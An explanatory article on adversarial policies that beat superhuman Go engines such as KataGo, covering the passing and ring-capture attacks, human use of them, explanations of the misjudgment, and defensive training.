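A little search defeats the trick. When KataGo used 8 visits per move, the adversary using the sampling variant won 15 per cent of games. Part of this drop came from the adversary predicting KataGo's moves poorly, since the recursive variant, which takes KataGo's search into account, still won 88 per cent. But at 16 visits the recursive variant won only 8 per cent, and from 32 visits the adversary could not beat KataGo. Giving the adversary more visits didn't help.

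This is probably because the refutation is so short. If KataGo's search tries a pass and then a pass in reply, the game is over, and the search can take the true result from the rules instead of using the value network. A few dozen visits are enough to find this line.

The trick stops working well below the roughly 128 visits that KataGo needs to surpass the best humans, which limits what the attack shows about superhuman play. However, the adversary had trained only against victims without search, so a different adversary might do better.

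### The dispute over scoring

The first version of the paper reported only the passing attack, and some Go players did not accept it as a real weakness because KataGo had won these games by human standards. A person in its position might well pass too, expecting both players to agree that the scattered stones were dead. Some suspected that KataGo passed because its training or settings made it follow this human custom.

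KataGo has optional features for playing people, including one that encourages it to pass when the game seems to be over and another that proposes which stones to remove. Wang and colleagues had switched these off. KataGo's network receives the scoring rules as part of its input, and they had set that input to the rules they used to score the games. KataGo trained under many combinations of rules, and this one was at least as common as any other. David Wu, KataGo's developer, estimated its share at a few per cent, or perhaps 10 to 20 per cent if nearly identical rules count. Even a few per cent of KataGo's 57 million training games is more than a million.

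This answers the objection that KataGo was playing a different game. KataGo had a winning position under rules it had trained on and received as input, and it still lost. Wu also reproduced the attack. But the objectors were right that the trick has little to do with skill at Go as people play it, and it wouldn't work under human scoring.

### The repair and its consequences

Wang and colleagues fixed the weakness with a few lines of ordinary code. After KataGo finishes its search, the code prevents it from passing unless its only legal moves are inside territory that is already permanently safe. The code also stops KataGo from playing inside that territory, where it might fill in its own liberties and lose the stones. An algorithm from 1976 determines which groups are permanently safe.

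The adversary lost all 1,600 test games against the repaired KataGo, which confirms that its earlier wins came from the early pass. The repair made KataGo slightly weaker in normal play. The repaired version won 456 of 1,000 games against the original without search and 461 of 1,000 with 2,048 visits, a loss of about 30 rating points. It also keeps playing long after a game is decided, which human opponents find frustrating.

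The repair also created a new weakness. In a seki, two opposing groups share their last liberties, and whoever plays there first loses their stones, so once the rest of the board is settled, both players should pass. Wang and colleagues show a position in which the original KataGo passes and wins by 8.5 points. The repaired version is not allowed to pass, so it plays into the seki and loses by 25.5. One of their later adversaries learned to set up such positions consistently, and it beat the repaired KataGo but lost to the original.

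Wang and colleagues repaired KataGo mainly to see what the method would find next. As long as the passing trick won nearly every game, training did little to push the adversary toward any other strategy. They then trained a new adversary from scratch against the repaired KataGo. They started with much weaker KataGo networks and, after reaching the strongest, raised that network's search in steps to 131,072 visits per move. This training took about a hundred times as much computation as the first attack. The new adversary won by capturing large ring-shaped groups, and it beat KataGo with or without the repair.

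## The cyclic attack: capturing ring-shaped groups in Go

Wang and colleagues trained an adversary against the repaired KataGo. It leads KataGo into building a group that forms a closed ring, then captures the whole group. The researchers call the ring a cyclic group and the program the cyclic adversary. Unlike the passing trick, this attack wins by capturing stones, so the result would be the same under human scoring.

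### A published game

Along with their paper, Wang and colleagues published a move-by-move account of one game, written by the Go expert on the team. KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move, a clearly superhuman setting, and the adversary played White.

White's first moves were poor by any normal standard, and before move 10 KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at over 90 per cent. A human playing Black from this position in a high-level match would also have had a large advantage.

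At move 20 White began building a small group in one quarter of the board around a two-by-two eye space, which is too compact to divide into two eyes, so the group would normally be judged dead. Elsewhere White mostly played close to the edge and left the centre to Black. The expert suspects this helped later, because KataGo was so strong in the centre that it could leave White's moves there unanswered.

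At move 74, White started to use its dead stones as part of an encirclement. Over more than 100 moves, it closed in on Black's stones in the top left, which had formed an isolated loop. Until White's move 189, Black could have saved the loop with any of several simple moves and won by a huge margin, but it played elsewhere. After move 189, Black could no longer save the loop, and the remaining 109 moves did not change the result.

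An amateur would have seen the danger with a routine check. A surrounded group survives only if it can make two eyes, break out, or capture some of the stones around it in time. White's stones inside the ring left little room for eyes, and White was closing the way out. That left a race to capture first, which players judge by counting moves. If White needs eight more moves to fill the ring's liberties and Black needs twelve to capture anything that would free it, White wins even if Black moves first. An amateur who gets that answer connects the ring to a safe group at once. The expert thinks that someone with only a few months' experience might find a saving move in this game.

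That one move changes the score by a large amount. Under area scoring, each captured stone shifts the margin by two points, because the point under it passes from one player's total to the other's. In a sample game on the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary captured 56 stones from KataGo at 4,096 visits. Most of those stones probably belonged to the ring, so its capture would have shifted the margin by around 100 points.

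KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99 per cent for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses just one move before the capture. In one game that Wang and colleagues picked at random, KataGo's estimate fluctuated sharply between moves 248 and 272 before it settled on a loss. The adversary's own estimates change much more slowly and are less extreme.

### How the attack developed

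The adversary began targeting rings partway through its training. The expert compared sample games from different stages and found no consistent strategy in the early ones. After about 220 million of the 545 million training steps, the adversary was beating KataGo, which was playing without search, by luring it into forming a large group that was short of liberties. Around that group the adversary left many single stones that KataGo could have captured immediately. The group was only sometimes a ring, and KataGo could usually save it until the last move. With a modest amount of search, KataGo could look far enough ahead to do so, and the adversary won almost no games against it at 4,096 visits.

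The adversary mostly used rings from about 270 million training steps onward. It didn't begin to set traps that took more moves to close until about 500 million steps, after which its results against deeper search improved sharply.

A very early and weak KataGo network became harder for the adversary to beat. According to the expert, this is because the network plays many unnecessary defensive moves when it is far ahead, as human beginners do, and some of these moves happen to save the large group. Stronger networks skip such moves because other moves gain more points.

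### Win rates and cost

The adversary used 600 visits per move in all the main tests. The version of KataGo "with the pass defence" is the repaired one.

| KataGo version | KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| with the pass defence | no search | 1,048 | 100% |
| original | no search | 1,000 | 100% |
| with the pass defence | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| original | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
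| original | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| original | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The adversary did slightly better against the original KataGo than against the repaired one, so its wins do not depend on any odd behaviour the repair introduced.

Most games end with a large margin. Of the adversary's 20 sample wins on the website, 18 were by more than 100 points. Its four listed losses ranged from 127.5 to 282.5 points. The adversary gives up most of the board to set up the capture, so it has little other territory when the capture fails.

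The expert also studied ten games that the adversary lost to KataGo at 1,600 visits. In every one, KataGo had formed a ring, or a ring with one stone missing. In four of them, the adversary could have captured it, or made sure of capturing it on its next turn, but let it escape. In some of these, the adversary predicted KataGo's reply from the policy network alone, so it missed a defence that KataGo's search would find. In the other six games, KataGo broke through the encirclement. Most of the moves it used were also normal ways to finish off a won game, so they don't show that KataGo had recognised the threat.

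A ring also needs a lot of board space. The adversary set up rings and won games only on boards of 12 by 12 or larger, while the passing trick worked on every board size tested.

Training the cyclic adversary took the equivalent of about 2,223 days on one V100 graphics processor, or 14.0 per cent of the lower estimate for KataGo's own training. The adversary played only about a million games, less than 2 per cent of KataGo's total, but each game took more computation because KataGo searched so deeply late in the training. An earlier version, trained with 7.6 per cent of KataGo's computation, was nearly as effective, winning 94 per cent of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

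### More search as a defence

An engine with unlimited search would never make a mistake, so the practical question is how much search is needed to stop the attack. KataGo lost 36 of 50 games to the adversary even when searching ten million visits per move, which takes over an hour per move on a high-end home computer. Ten million visits is more than 100 times the search that ELF OpenGo used to win its 20 games against professionals, and about 17,000 times the adversary's own 600 visits.

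Its results did improve with search. The fall from 97.3 per cent at 4,096 visits to 82 and 72 per cent is too large to be chance. The difference between 82 and 72 per cent could easily be chance, since each figure comes from only 50 games and the 95 per cent confidence intervals run from about 69 to 91 and from about 58 to 84 per cent.

Wang and colleagues tested directly whether KataGo judges rings better when it searches more, because the adversary's lower win rate could also have other causes. The adversary predicts a deep-searching opponent less accurately, and KataGo may build fewer rings at those settings. They took ten games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits to an earlier version of the adversary and found the last position in each where KataGo could still have won. They then gave KataGo more visits and recorded whether it ranked a winning move first.

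| Visits | Positions in which KataGo preferred a winning move |
|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 of 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 of 10 |
| 50,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 100,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 250,000 | 7 of 10 |
| 500,000 | 8 of 10 |

So search does help, but that adversary had trained only against KataGo with up to 256 visits. The final adversary, which had trained against much deeper search, set traps that took more moves to complete. In 25 wins by the earlier adversary against KataGo at 1,600 visits, the capture came on average 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win. The average was 8.4 moves in 25 wins by the final adversary against KataGo at ten million visits.

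Two extra moves matter because the number of possible continuations multiplies with each one. If a search considered four moves at every turn, it would examine 4⁶ = 4,096 lines to look six moves ahead and 4⁸ = 65,536 to look eight moves ahead. KataGo's search is more selective, but the number of lines still shows the same kind of growth. As long as the value network misjudges the ring, its evaluations of positions before the capture give little warning.

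In a final test, Wang and colleagues took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits and had it search each one with a billion visits. It chose a losing move in all five. They estimate that a billion visits is about 100 times the search used in typical computer tournaments. More search can therefore make the attack less reliable, but an engine's operator cannot realistically use enough to stop an opponent that has trained against deep search.

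The adversary did best with between 128 and 600 visits. Searching further did not help it and may have hurt it.

### Losing to a novice

On the Elo scale, a program that beats KataGo 97 per cent of the time would be rated about 620 points above it. KataGo at 4,096 visits is already far stronger than any human player, so that rating would make the adversary by far the strongest Go player in the world.

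Tony Wang, one of the paper's authors and a novice at Go, beat it twice. According to *Human games*, a page on the researchers' website, he won by 65.5 points with White and by 36.5 with Black. The adversary also played more than 2,300 games against the public on the KGS server over a month. It reached a rank of around 17 kyu, which is a novice's level. (Kyu grades count down as players improve, from about 30 for a complete beginner to 1.)

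The adversary beats KataGo but loses to a novice, and KataGo would easily beat any novice. This is the rock-paper-scissors pattern from the first section. It also shows that the adversary, trained with 14 per cent of KataGo's training budget, is not simply a better Go player.

One flaw in the test is that the adversary still used KataGo's network to predict its human opponents' replies, and that network is a poor model of a beginner. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model would have changed much, because the adversary also does badly against some other versions of KataGo.

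### Other engines

To test whether the weakness was specific to KataGo, Wang and colleagues ran the adversary, with no further training, against two other engines that they expected to be superhuman at the settings used. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1 per cent) against Leela Zero with up to 40,000 visits per move, and 5 of 142 (3.5 per cent) against ELF OpenGo with 80,000. The adversary's search still modelled its opponent as KataGo, so it repeatedly mispredicted the other engines' moves.

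These win rates are impressive for an adversary that loses to beginners. Tony Wang worked out in an online discussion that a player who wins 3.5 per cent of games against the top-ranked human would be among the best 250 in the world. The adversary won its games against the two engines by capturing rings.

In the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, one reader argued that the low rates showed a problem with one particular program. David Wu, KataGo's developer, replied that he had run Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo on test positions by hand, and that all three badly misjudged rings. He allowed that some engines may tend to form rings less often, but he thought the main reason for the low rates was that the adversary had trained only against KataGo. The reader withdrew the objection.

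### Human players

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games and then used it himself without computer help during play. According to the LessWrong post, he was a 6-dan amateur when he was active, roughly equivalent to an international master in chess. Leading professionals are much stronger, and even they cannot normally beat these engines.

His main opponent was JBXKata005, a customised KataGo that had no connection to the researchers. It was then the strongest program available on KGS. He won 14 of 15 games. In the other game he also captured the ring, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. He then gave it three, five and nine handicap stones and won each time. A top professional given nine stones would be practically certain to beat any opponent, human or machine.

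Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits. He was less consistent against Leela Zero than against the KataGo bot, winning six of nine games in a longer series against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits.

Pelrine's method, which the LessWrong post describes step by step, differs slightly from the adversary's. The player first makes a small group inside the engine's territory with barely enough room to live. When the engine surrounds this group, the player loosely surrounds the engine's ring of stones and then starts to take away its liberties. The engine can't save the ring by capturing the group inside it, because that group is alive. Pelrine also has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

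The outer encirclement does not have to be tight. In the published nine-stone game, Pelrine had completed the encirclement by move 141, but it was full of defects, and the bot could easily have made two eyes inside it or captured important stones. It did neither and resigned at move 227. In an even game against the same bot, the bot could no longer save its ring by move 189, although the ring still had several liberties. The bot resigned nearly 40 moves later, after Pelrine captured the ring.

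Pelrine told the Financial Times, as Mezha.Media reported, that the method is "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult" to learn. Other people have learned it. The Go teacher Nick Sibicky demonstrated it on YouTube in April 2023, according to a MetaFilter post, *How to Beat Superhuman AIs* (2023). Wang and colleagues list successful human attacks on KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai, an engine derived from Leela Zero. They give no win rates for the attacks by other people, so the list doesn't show how often these engines lose to the method.

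### Ke Jie's account

In August 2026 Ke Jie, a Chinese professional with eight world titles, described something similar in a livestream. According to 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), he said that people can beat the strongest engines by "playing dumb". Ke had lost 0–3 to AlphaGo in 2017 and had once said he would lack confidence against it even with a three-stone start.

By his account, researchers had set very weak programs against strong ones, and people then found they could copy the method. The player makes messy moves, the engine follows along, and the engine's position slowly dies. He said this works even when the engine receives a nine-stone handicap, and he described it as exploiting a bug rather than winning through real strength. He added that he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known about it at the time.

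The history Ke gives is almost certainly that of the cyclic attack. Like the work of Wang and colleagues, it includes a weak program that beats a strong one, people who learn from the weak program, and a win with a nine-stone handicap. His description of how the attack works is a poorer match. The report never mentions rings, and in it Ke says the engine fails because it can't tell what its opponent is doing. Strange moves alone are not enough to beat the engine. None of the simple players that Wang and colleagues tried worked well against the repaired KataGo, even when it played without search. The engine loses because it leaves the decisive moves unanswered, not because it follows its opponent around. Ke may have simplified for a general audience, or the report may have left out the details.

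His claim about AlphaGo is plausible, since every related engine that people have tested shares the weakness, but nobody outside DeepMind can check it. The report also gives no game record to support his claim about the strongest engines of 2026. KataGo has trained on ring positions since December 2022, so a win against the 2022 network does not show that the same method still works.

### The dispute over "superhuman"

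*Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, a 2022 workshop version of the paper by Wang, Gleave and colleagues, reported a win rate above 80 per cent against KataGo with enough search to be "near-superhuman". The researchers changed "Professional-Level" to "Superhuman" in the 2023 title because by then the attack worked against KataGo at settings far above human strength.

The LessWrong post drew the opposite conclusion from the same results, arguing that if strong amateurs can beat the best engines, the engines are not superhuman at Go, whatever their ratings. An earlier version called Go "unsolved". Readers objected to the term because a solved game is one whose result under perfect play is known. Go has never been solved in that sense, and an engine can be far stronger than people without solving it.

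A more serious objection concerned who had really won. One reader pointed out that a training program had found the strategy using a great deal of computation, and that the human only carried it out. Engadget's headline, *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*, credits both. The post's author replied that chess players routinely prepare with computers, and that if someone beat Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player, with a surprise opening prepared using an engine, people would still say that the person had won. The critic answered that it would be a borderline case if the person could query a perfect simulation of Carlsen millions of times.

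The author's best reply was that nobody can memorise a whole tree of winning moves, so Pelrine had to learn a general idea and apply it to positions he had never seen, as people do when a human teaches them tactics. That seems right for his games, since he chose every move himself. The comparison with Carlsen fails for a different reason, which is that Carlsen would probably avoid the opening after one loss or have an answer ready the next time. A released network doesn't change between games, so the bot on KGS kept losing to the same plan.

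Others still call the engines superhuman but limit what the word covers. Cohen, in *The weakness of AI Go programs*, holds that engines play far better than any human but can lose to people who know the weakness. CHAI's summary of the research, *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes*, argues that a system can surpass top professionals in the common case but do worse than an amateur in other cases. Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* calls such superiority fragile.

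The two sides disagree less about the facts than about which opponents should count. KataGo's superiority over players who use ordinary strategies is well established. Before Shin Jin-seo's wins in July 2026, it had dominated professionals even when giving them two stones, according to a Korean newspaper cited in 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). "Superhuman" accurately describes that strength, but if it means that no human can win, it was false for KataGo by early 2023, when an amateur who knew what to look for could give a top KataGo bot nine stones and beat it.

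## Why Go engines misjudge ring-shaped groups

David Wu proposed the best-known explanation of the cyclic attack in early 2023. He thinks KataGo's network learned a way of counting a group's liberties that works for almost every shape but far overcounts them for a large ring. At the time, he was more than 70 per cent confident that this was broadly right.

### Counting by passing messages

The 2022 KataGo network is a convolutional network that stores a set of numbers for each point on the board. Each layer recalculates a point's numbers from those in the three-by-three square around it, so information moves only one point per layer. KataGo also sends some board-wide averages to every point, but these don't show which stones belong to the same group.

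To judge a large group, the network must combine information about liberties on opposite sides of the board. Wu suggests that it passes partial counts along the connected stones. If a count of three reaches a stone from the east and the stone has one liberty of its own, a count of four continues to the west. Counts also travel from west to east. The group's total is the stone's own liberties plus the counts that arrive from each side.

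Passing liberty counts from stone to stone works for any group that branches like a tree, because only one path connects any two stones and each liberty is counted once. In a ring, a count can travel back to its starting point. The count doesn't show which liberties it already includes, so the network counts them again.

In a simplified, invented example, eight stones each have one liberty that no other stone touches. A count travels in one direction and grows by one at each stone.

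| Steps | Highest count on an open chain | Count on a ring |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 16 | 8 | 16 |
| 40 | 8 | 40 |

Both groups have eight liberties. On the open chain the count stops at 8 because the chain ends, but on the ring it keeps growing until the last layer. The 2022 network has 40 blocks of layers, enough for a count to go around a ring of 20 stones at least twice. The real calculation is surely less tidy, since each layer learns its own rule and doesn't have to add whole numbers.

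The smallest possible ring has eight stones around a single empty point and is an ordinary eye. Wu says rings this small cause the network no problems in practice, because a few layers cover the whole shape and because such rings appear in games all the time.

To handle large rings correctly, the network would need to track where each count came from. Wu expects this to be harder to learn and to use more of the network's capacity. He estimates that large rings that are not already safe for some other reason occur in fewer than 0.1 per cent of games. A notable case comes up in top professional play only every few years and is usually reported in Go news. Because the simple method almost always works, training is unlikely to replace it.

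Miscounting liberties probably explains only part of the problem. KataGo's inputs, which Wu listed in 2019, include markers for stones with one, two or three liberties, so the network doesn't have to work out these low counts. A ring must normally carry such markers during the last few moves before its capture, yet KataGo often stays confident until the final move, so something other than the count must be wrong by then.

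The network may also misjudge eyes. An eye is false if the stones around it connect only through the eye itself, because the opponent can threaten to capture some of those stones and force the owner to fill the eye. In a ring-shaped group, the same stones may also connect around the ring, which makes the eye real. When Wu picked ring positions for KataGo to train on, he varied the number of liberties and the number of these apparently false eyes, according to a message that Wang and colleagues quote.

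### Breaking the ring

One reader of Wu's explanation doubted it was complete, since KataGo correctly solves many problems where a group has interior liberties. Wu replied that this supported his view, because KataGo failed specifically when a large ring was present.

He had also edited positions to test the idea. Go stones do not connect diagonally, so he could cut a ring at one point and still keep the group inside from escaping. This made KataGo's error disappear across many positions, whether the ring's liberties were mostly on the outside or shared with the inner group. So the error depends on the surrounding stones linking back to themselves, not simply on having an enemy group inside.

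Wang and colleagues took two positions containing a ring-shaped group, one built by hand and one from a game between KataGo and a person, and broke the ring in each by changing the colour of one stone or two neighbouring stones. The edits changed the score by at most one point and did not affect any group's liberties or safety, or the best next moves. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the positions very differently before and after the edits.

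The team's Go expert thinks the network also treats a ring with one stone missing as a ring. This is harder to explain, because counts that passed only between touching stones would stop at the gap. The network may treat stones as connected when the opponent can't separate them, as human players do, but this is a guess.

Other engines make the same error as KataGo. In addition to those already mentioned, the Chinese engine Golaxy loses to ring attacks, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*. Different teams built these engines, so a bug in KataGo's code is an unlikely cause. But the open-source engines all combine convolutional networks with self-play, and the closed ones probably do too, so the shared weakness doesn't show which of the two is responsible.

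### Inside the network

Wang and colleagues also looked for the error inside the network by comparing its activations, the numbers each layer calculates. A layer of the 2022 network has 256 channels, each a map with one number for every point on the board.

One analysis compared nine versions of KataGo on the same positions, without search. These were the main 2022 network, four earlier versions and four later ones, the last two of which had trained on ring positions. In one ring position from a real game, the final version's activations closely matched those of the 2022 network up to about layer 11, then diverged, most sharply from around layer 21. Versions without ring training differed much less from the 2022 network, so the divergence probably came from training on ring positions rather than from additional training in general.

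At layer 26, two or three channels differed across the entire board. The researchers then kept the network the same and compared the ring position with its broken version, which differed by one stone, and the same channels stood out. These channels also stood out in the hand-built position and, more faintly, in a position where the ring was safe from capture. As a check, the researchers changed a stone in a position where the ring was already broken and found nothing unusual in those channels.

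This is good evidence that the network calculates something that depends on whether a ring is closed, and that training on rings changes the same part of the calculation. It is not direct evidence of double-counting. The versions began to differ before layer 26, so Wang and colleagues say these channels may reflect the error without causing it. A stronger test would be to alter the channels and check whether the evaluation improves. Another would be to check whether some quantity keeps growing from layer to layer as it passes around the ring, as it should if Wu's explanation is right.

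No interpretability study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tried either test. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) measures the tension in a position by altering the position and recording how KataGo's predictions of who will own each point change. It does not examine how the network arrives at those predictions.

### How the error survives search

A false estimate from the network would matter little if search corrected it. To see when search does so, Wang and colleagues tracked KataGo's prediction error during games in which it used 4,096 search visits per move. They defined the error as −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability KataGo gave to the actual result. A 50 per cent estimate gives an error of 0.69, and 99 per cent confidence in the wrong result gives 4.6.

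In games the adversary won, the average error stayed high for most of the game and did not approach the self-play level until 40 to 50 moves before the end. KataGo's estimated chance of winning often stays near 100% until one move before the capture. *Adversarial policies in Go* points out that by then KataGo's position may have been beyond saving for many moves.

Looking ahead helps so little because of the search rule described in the first section. If the value network rates the ring as safe, nearly every move appears to win, so their values are almost equal and the search divides its visits roughly in proportion to the policy network's probabilities. The move that saves the ring tends to have a low probability, because it protects stones that already look safe while other moves gain points. At a probability of 0.1 per cent, it would receive about four of 4,096 visits.

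Extra visits to the saving move alone would not be enough, because they would show only that it wins, and the search already rates the other moves as winning too. The search must also find that those other moves lose, which requires following the attack until the ring is captured or very nearly captured. The same network also assigns probabilities to the opponent's moves, and it is likely to give the attacking moves low ones because the attack looks hopeless.

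In a hypothetical case where the attack takes four moves and each has a probability of 5 per cent, about one visit in 160,000 follows all of them, even if KataGo's own replies never lead the search elsewhere. If the attack takes five moves at 1 per cent each, the figure is one in ten billion. Probabilities this low would explain why KataGo still chose losing moves in the five positions where it had a billion visits.

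When the search does reach the capture, the loss barely changes the average at first. On a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, a 99 per cent chance of winning is worth 0.98. If one visit in a thousand finds a loss and the rest have that value, the average falls only to about 0.978. The search then starts to visit the opponent's attacking moves more often, so it finds more losses and the average falls faster. This is probably why KataGo's estimate tends to collapse suddenly rather than gradually.

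The effect appears even in very short traps. Wang and colleagues examined six games in which KataGo, searching 1,600 visits, made its losing move only three moves before the capture. With 5,000 visits, it still chose a wrong move in all six positions. It found the right move in two positions with 50,000 visits and in five with 500,000. In the last position, it still failed with a million visits but found the right move with 2.5 million.

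KataGo can also delay the capture by making a strong threat elsewhere that the opponent has to answer. This adds two moves before the capture but leaves the fight over the ring unchanged. Wang and colleagues found many positions with such delaying moves. When they tested whether more search helped, they counted these moves as neither correct nor wrong.

### Convolution, scarce examples or self-play

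Wu attributes the misjudgment of ring-shaped groups to a combination of the convolutional network and a shortage of examples. Other researchers have put more weight on self-play. All three could contribute, but experiments have tested some more thoroughly than others.

One simple version of the convolution theory is that information travels too slowly through the network to cover a whole ring. The researchers who developed the attack tested this by training networks whose layers drew on a larger area around each point. These networks misjudged rings as badly as before. The test was imperfect because the networks learned from old KataGo games instead of generating new ones through self-play. The result is also little evidence against Wu's theory, because a larger area lets counts travel faster, but they can still go around a big ring more than once.

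A transformer offers a stronger test of whether convolution causes the problem, because a single layer can pass information between any two points on the board. Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer engine through self-play and found that it still lost to ring attacks. It misjudged rings even on 11-by-11 boards, where distances are short. They concluded that convolution is not the cause, though they did not rule out that a much deeper transformer would solve the problem.

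That result shows that an engine can have the weakness without a convolutional network, though convolution may still make a difference. A transformer can compare distant points directly, but it still has to work out which stones are connected, and if rings are rare in training, it may learn a shortcut that fails on them. Wu said beforehand that he didn't know whether transformers would do better.

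Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, found that mixing the two designs does help. They trained two ten-block networks on a million games between strong human players, one purely convolutional and the other with transformer blocks placed among the convolutional ones. The mixed network had a mean squared error of 1.07 on ring positions, compared with 2.58 for the convolutional network. On a set of 24 games from the cyclic adversary, the attack's success rate was 24 per cent against the mixed network and 70 per cent against the convolutional one. The mixed network also recognised ladders, which also stretch across the board, with 80 per cent accuracy instead of 59.

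So the type of network seems to affect the size of the error, but the mixed network still judged rings poorly. If Ju and colleagues used AlphaZero's usual scale of −1 to +1, a program that rated every position as even would have an error of 1, slightly better than the mixed network's 1.07. Because the 24 games came from an existing adversary, they don't show how the mixed network would do against one trained to beat it.

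Neither of the two networks in the same experiment had ever played against itself, yet the convolutional one misjudged rings badly, so self-play can't be necessary for the error. Human games don't solve the shortage of examples, though, because large unsettled rings are rare in them too.

Self-play, which Tseng and colleagues suspect is the cause, could still reinforce the error. When a vulnerable ring appears in a training game, the opponent uses the same network, so it may also rate the ring as safe and play elsewhere. If the ring's owner then wins, the value network learns from a game in which a vulnerable ring belonged to the winner. No experiment has measured how often this happens.

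There is more direct evidence that examples matter. Wu began using ring positions to start a few tenths of a per cent of KataGo's self-play games, and within two months its predictions for many such positions had changed dramatically. The network was still convolutional and still learned through self-play. The adversary's network was also convolutional, but it had trained on large numbers of ring games and judged them well enough to win consistently. Wang and colleagues suspect that it sometimes misjudges rings too.

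A few examples do not cover every case, however. Rings differ in size, in how many eyes they have, in whether the group inside is alive and in whether they must win a race against stones inside, outside or both, and these features can combine in a very large number of ways. Self-play explores ordinary fights of similar complexity reasonably well, but Wu thinks too little of what the network learns from them carries over to rings. A network that has learned one kind of ring may also misjudge another that a person would find equally easy.

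Together, the results suggest that the main cause of the error is too few examples of ring-shaped groups. Convolution probably makes the error worse, and self-play may help preserve it. Double-counting is plausible but still a hypothesis, because nobody knows what the network calculates when it evaluates a ring.

KataGo's newest networks will not easily show whether a different network design helps engines judge ring-shaped groups. The project released transformer networks in 2026, and the Go analysis service AI Sensei's announcement *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* reports fewer misreadings in complicated fights. But KataGo's training now includes ring positions, so if the new networks judge rings well, either the new design or those examples could be the reason. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to train both types of network from scratch, with and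 without ring positions, and then train a new adversary against each.

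## Three attempts to make Go engines resistant

Engines may misjudge rings because they have seen too few of them, and convolution may make the error worse. Tseng and colleagues therefore tested two versions of KataGo that had trained on more rings and an engine that used a transformer instead of a convolutional network. KataGo's developer had added ring positions to the first version's training, and Tseng's team had put the second through nine rounds of attack and defence. The team trained new adversaries against each engine, since an engine that has learned to stop one attack may still lose to a slightly different one. All three lost a large share of their games to at least one new adversary, even at superhuman settings.

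With a good defence, training a winning adversary should also take a lot of compute, and the engine should be able to overcome an attack by searching more. To judge the effect of search, the researchers compared how each engine did against an adversary with how it did against a copy of itself limited to a fixed number of visits. The adversaries again used 600 visits per move.

### KataGo's training on ring positions

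In December 2022 David Wu set 0.08 per cent of KataGo's self-play games to start from hand-written positions based on the cyclic adversary's games. The share grew to a few tenths of a per cent as online players found other kinds of ring and Wu added those. These games start with the ring already on the board, so KataGo has to play out the fight against itself and learns from the result. Nearly all its games are unaffected, so it loses little general strength.

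The networks trained this way beat the original adversary. But when Wang and colleagues resumed that adversary's training against a KataGo network from May 2023, it won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits. *Adversarial policies in Go* contrasts this result with the passing trick, which a few lines of code had stopped. Tseng and colleagues then attacked networks from December 2023 and May 2024, which had received 3.3 and 4.7 times as much training that included ring positions.

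| KataGo network | Attack | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | second retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | second retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| December 2023 | gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | larger-ring attack | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | larger-ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |

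The ring adversary that beat the December 2023 network built almost the same shape inside the ring in every game, whereas the original adversary had varied the shape. Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo's training had made many versions of the attack ineffective, leaving fewer that still worked.

In February 2024 Wu added positions from this adversary and from the gift attack, a new trick that does not use rings. The additions cut the ring adversary's win rate against the May 2024 network from 65 to 3 per cent at 4,096 visits, and the gift adversary's from 91 per cent to zero at 512 visits.

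The researchers then took the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network and trained it further against the May 2024 one. This took 293 GPU-days (days on one V100 graphics processor), or about 0.7 per cent of the computation used to train the KataGo network. The new adversary surrounds a bigger, oblong ring. It also beat the December 2023 network in 35 per cent of games at 65,536 visits, so the weakness existed before the February additions, but the earlier adversary had not found it.

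*Positional adversarial training*, a page on the researchers' website, describes one of the adversary's wins against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits. The adversary outlined the inside group by move 63, then spent more than 50 moves scattering stones nearby and playing on the other side of the board. It began surrounding KataGo's stones in earnest only around move 129. KataGo's own move 198 closed the ring and made it impossible to save. The adversary captured the ring at move 233.

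Kellin Pelrine, the amateur who had beaten earlier KataGo bots, learned both new ring attacks from the adversaries' games and used them without computer help against the December 2023 network. The narrower attack was much harder to copy. He failed more than 20 times with KataGo at 512 visits before he won with a move that both threatened to cut off a tail of KataGo's stones and filled one of the ring's liberties. KataGo gave up the tail, which would still have left it well ahead if the ring had survived. It then had one more chance to save the ring, by capturing some of the stones inside, but played elsewhere. When the researchers gave it 4,096 visits at the critical point, it still chose the wrong move.

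The larger ring was easier, and Pelrine won on his third attempt, with KataGo searching 4,096 visits. So the added training made one version of the attack difficult for a person to carry out, but a strong amateur could still use another.

### The gift attack

The gift attack depends on superko, the rule that a move may not recreate an earlier position. The rule has two common versions. Under positional superko, a position is only the arrangement of stones on the board. Under situational superko, it also includes whose turn it is, so the same arrangement may recur if the other player is next to move.

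Suppose KataGo is playing White and a single white stone sits beside Black's group. White adds a second stone next to it, making a pair with one liberty. Black plays on that liberty and captures both. Black's capturing stone now has only one liberty, the point where the first white stone was. If White played there, it would capture the black stone and restore the board exactly as it was before White added the second stone. Positional superko, which applied in these games, forbids that move. Situational superko would allow it, because the next turn would be Black's instead of White's.

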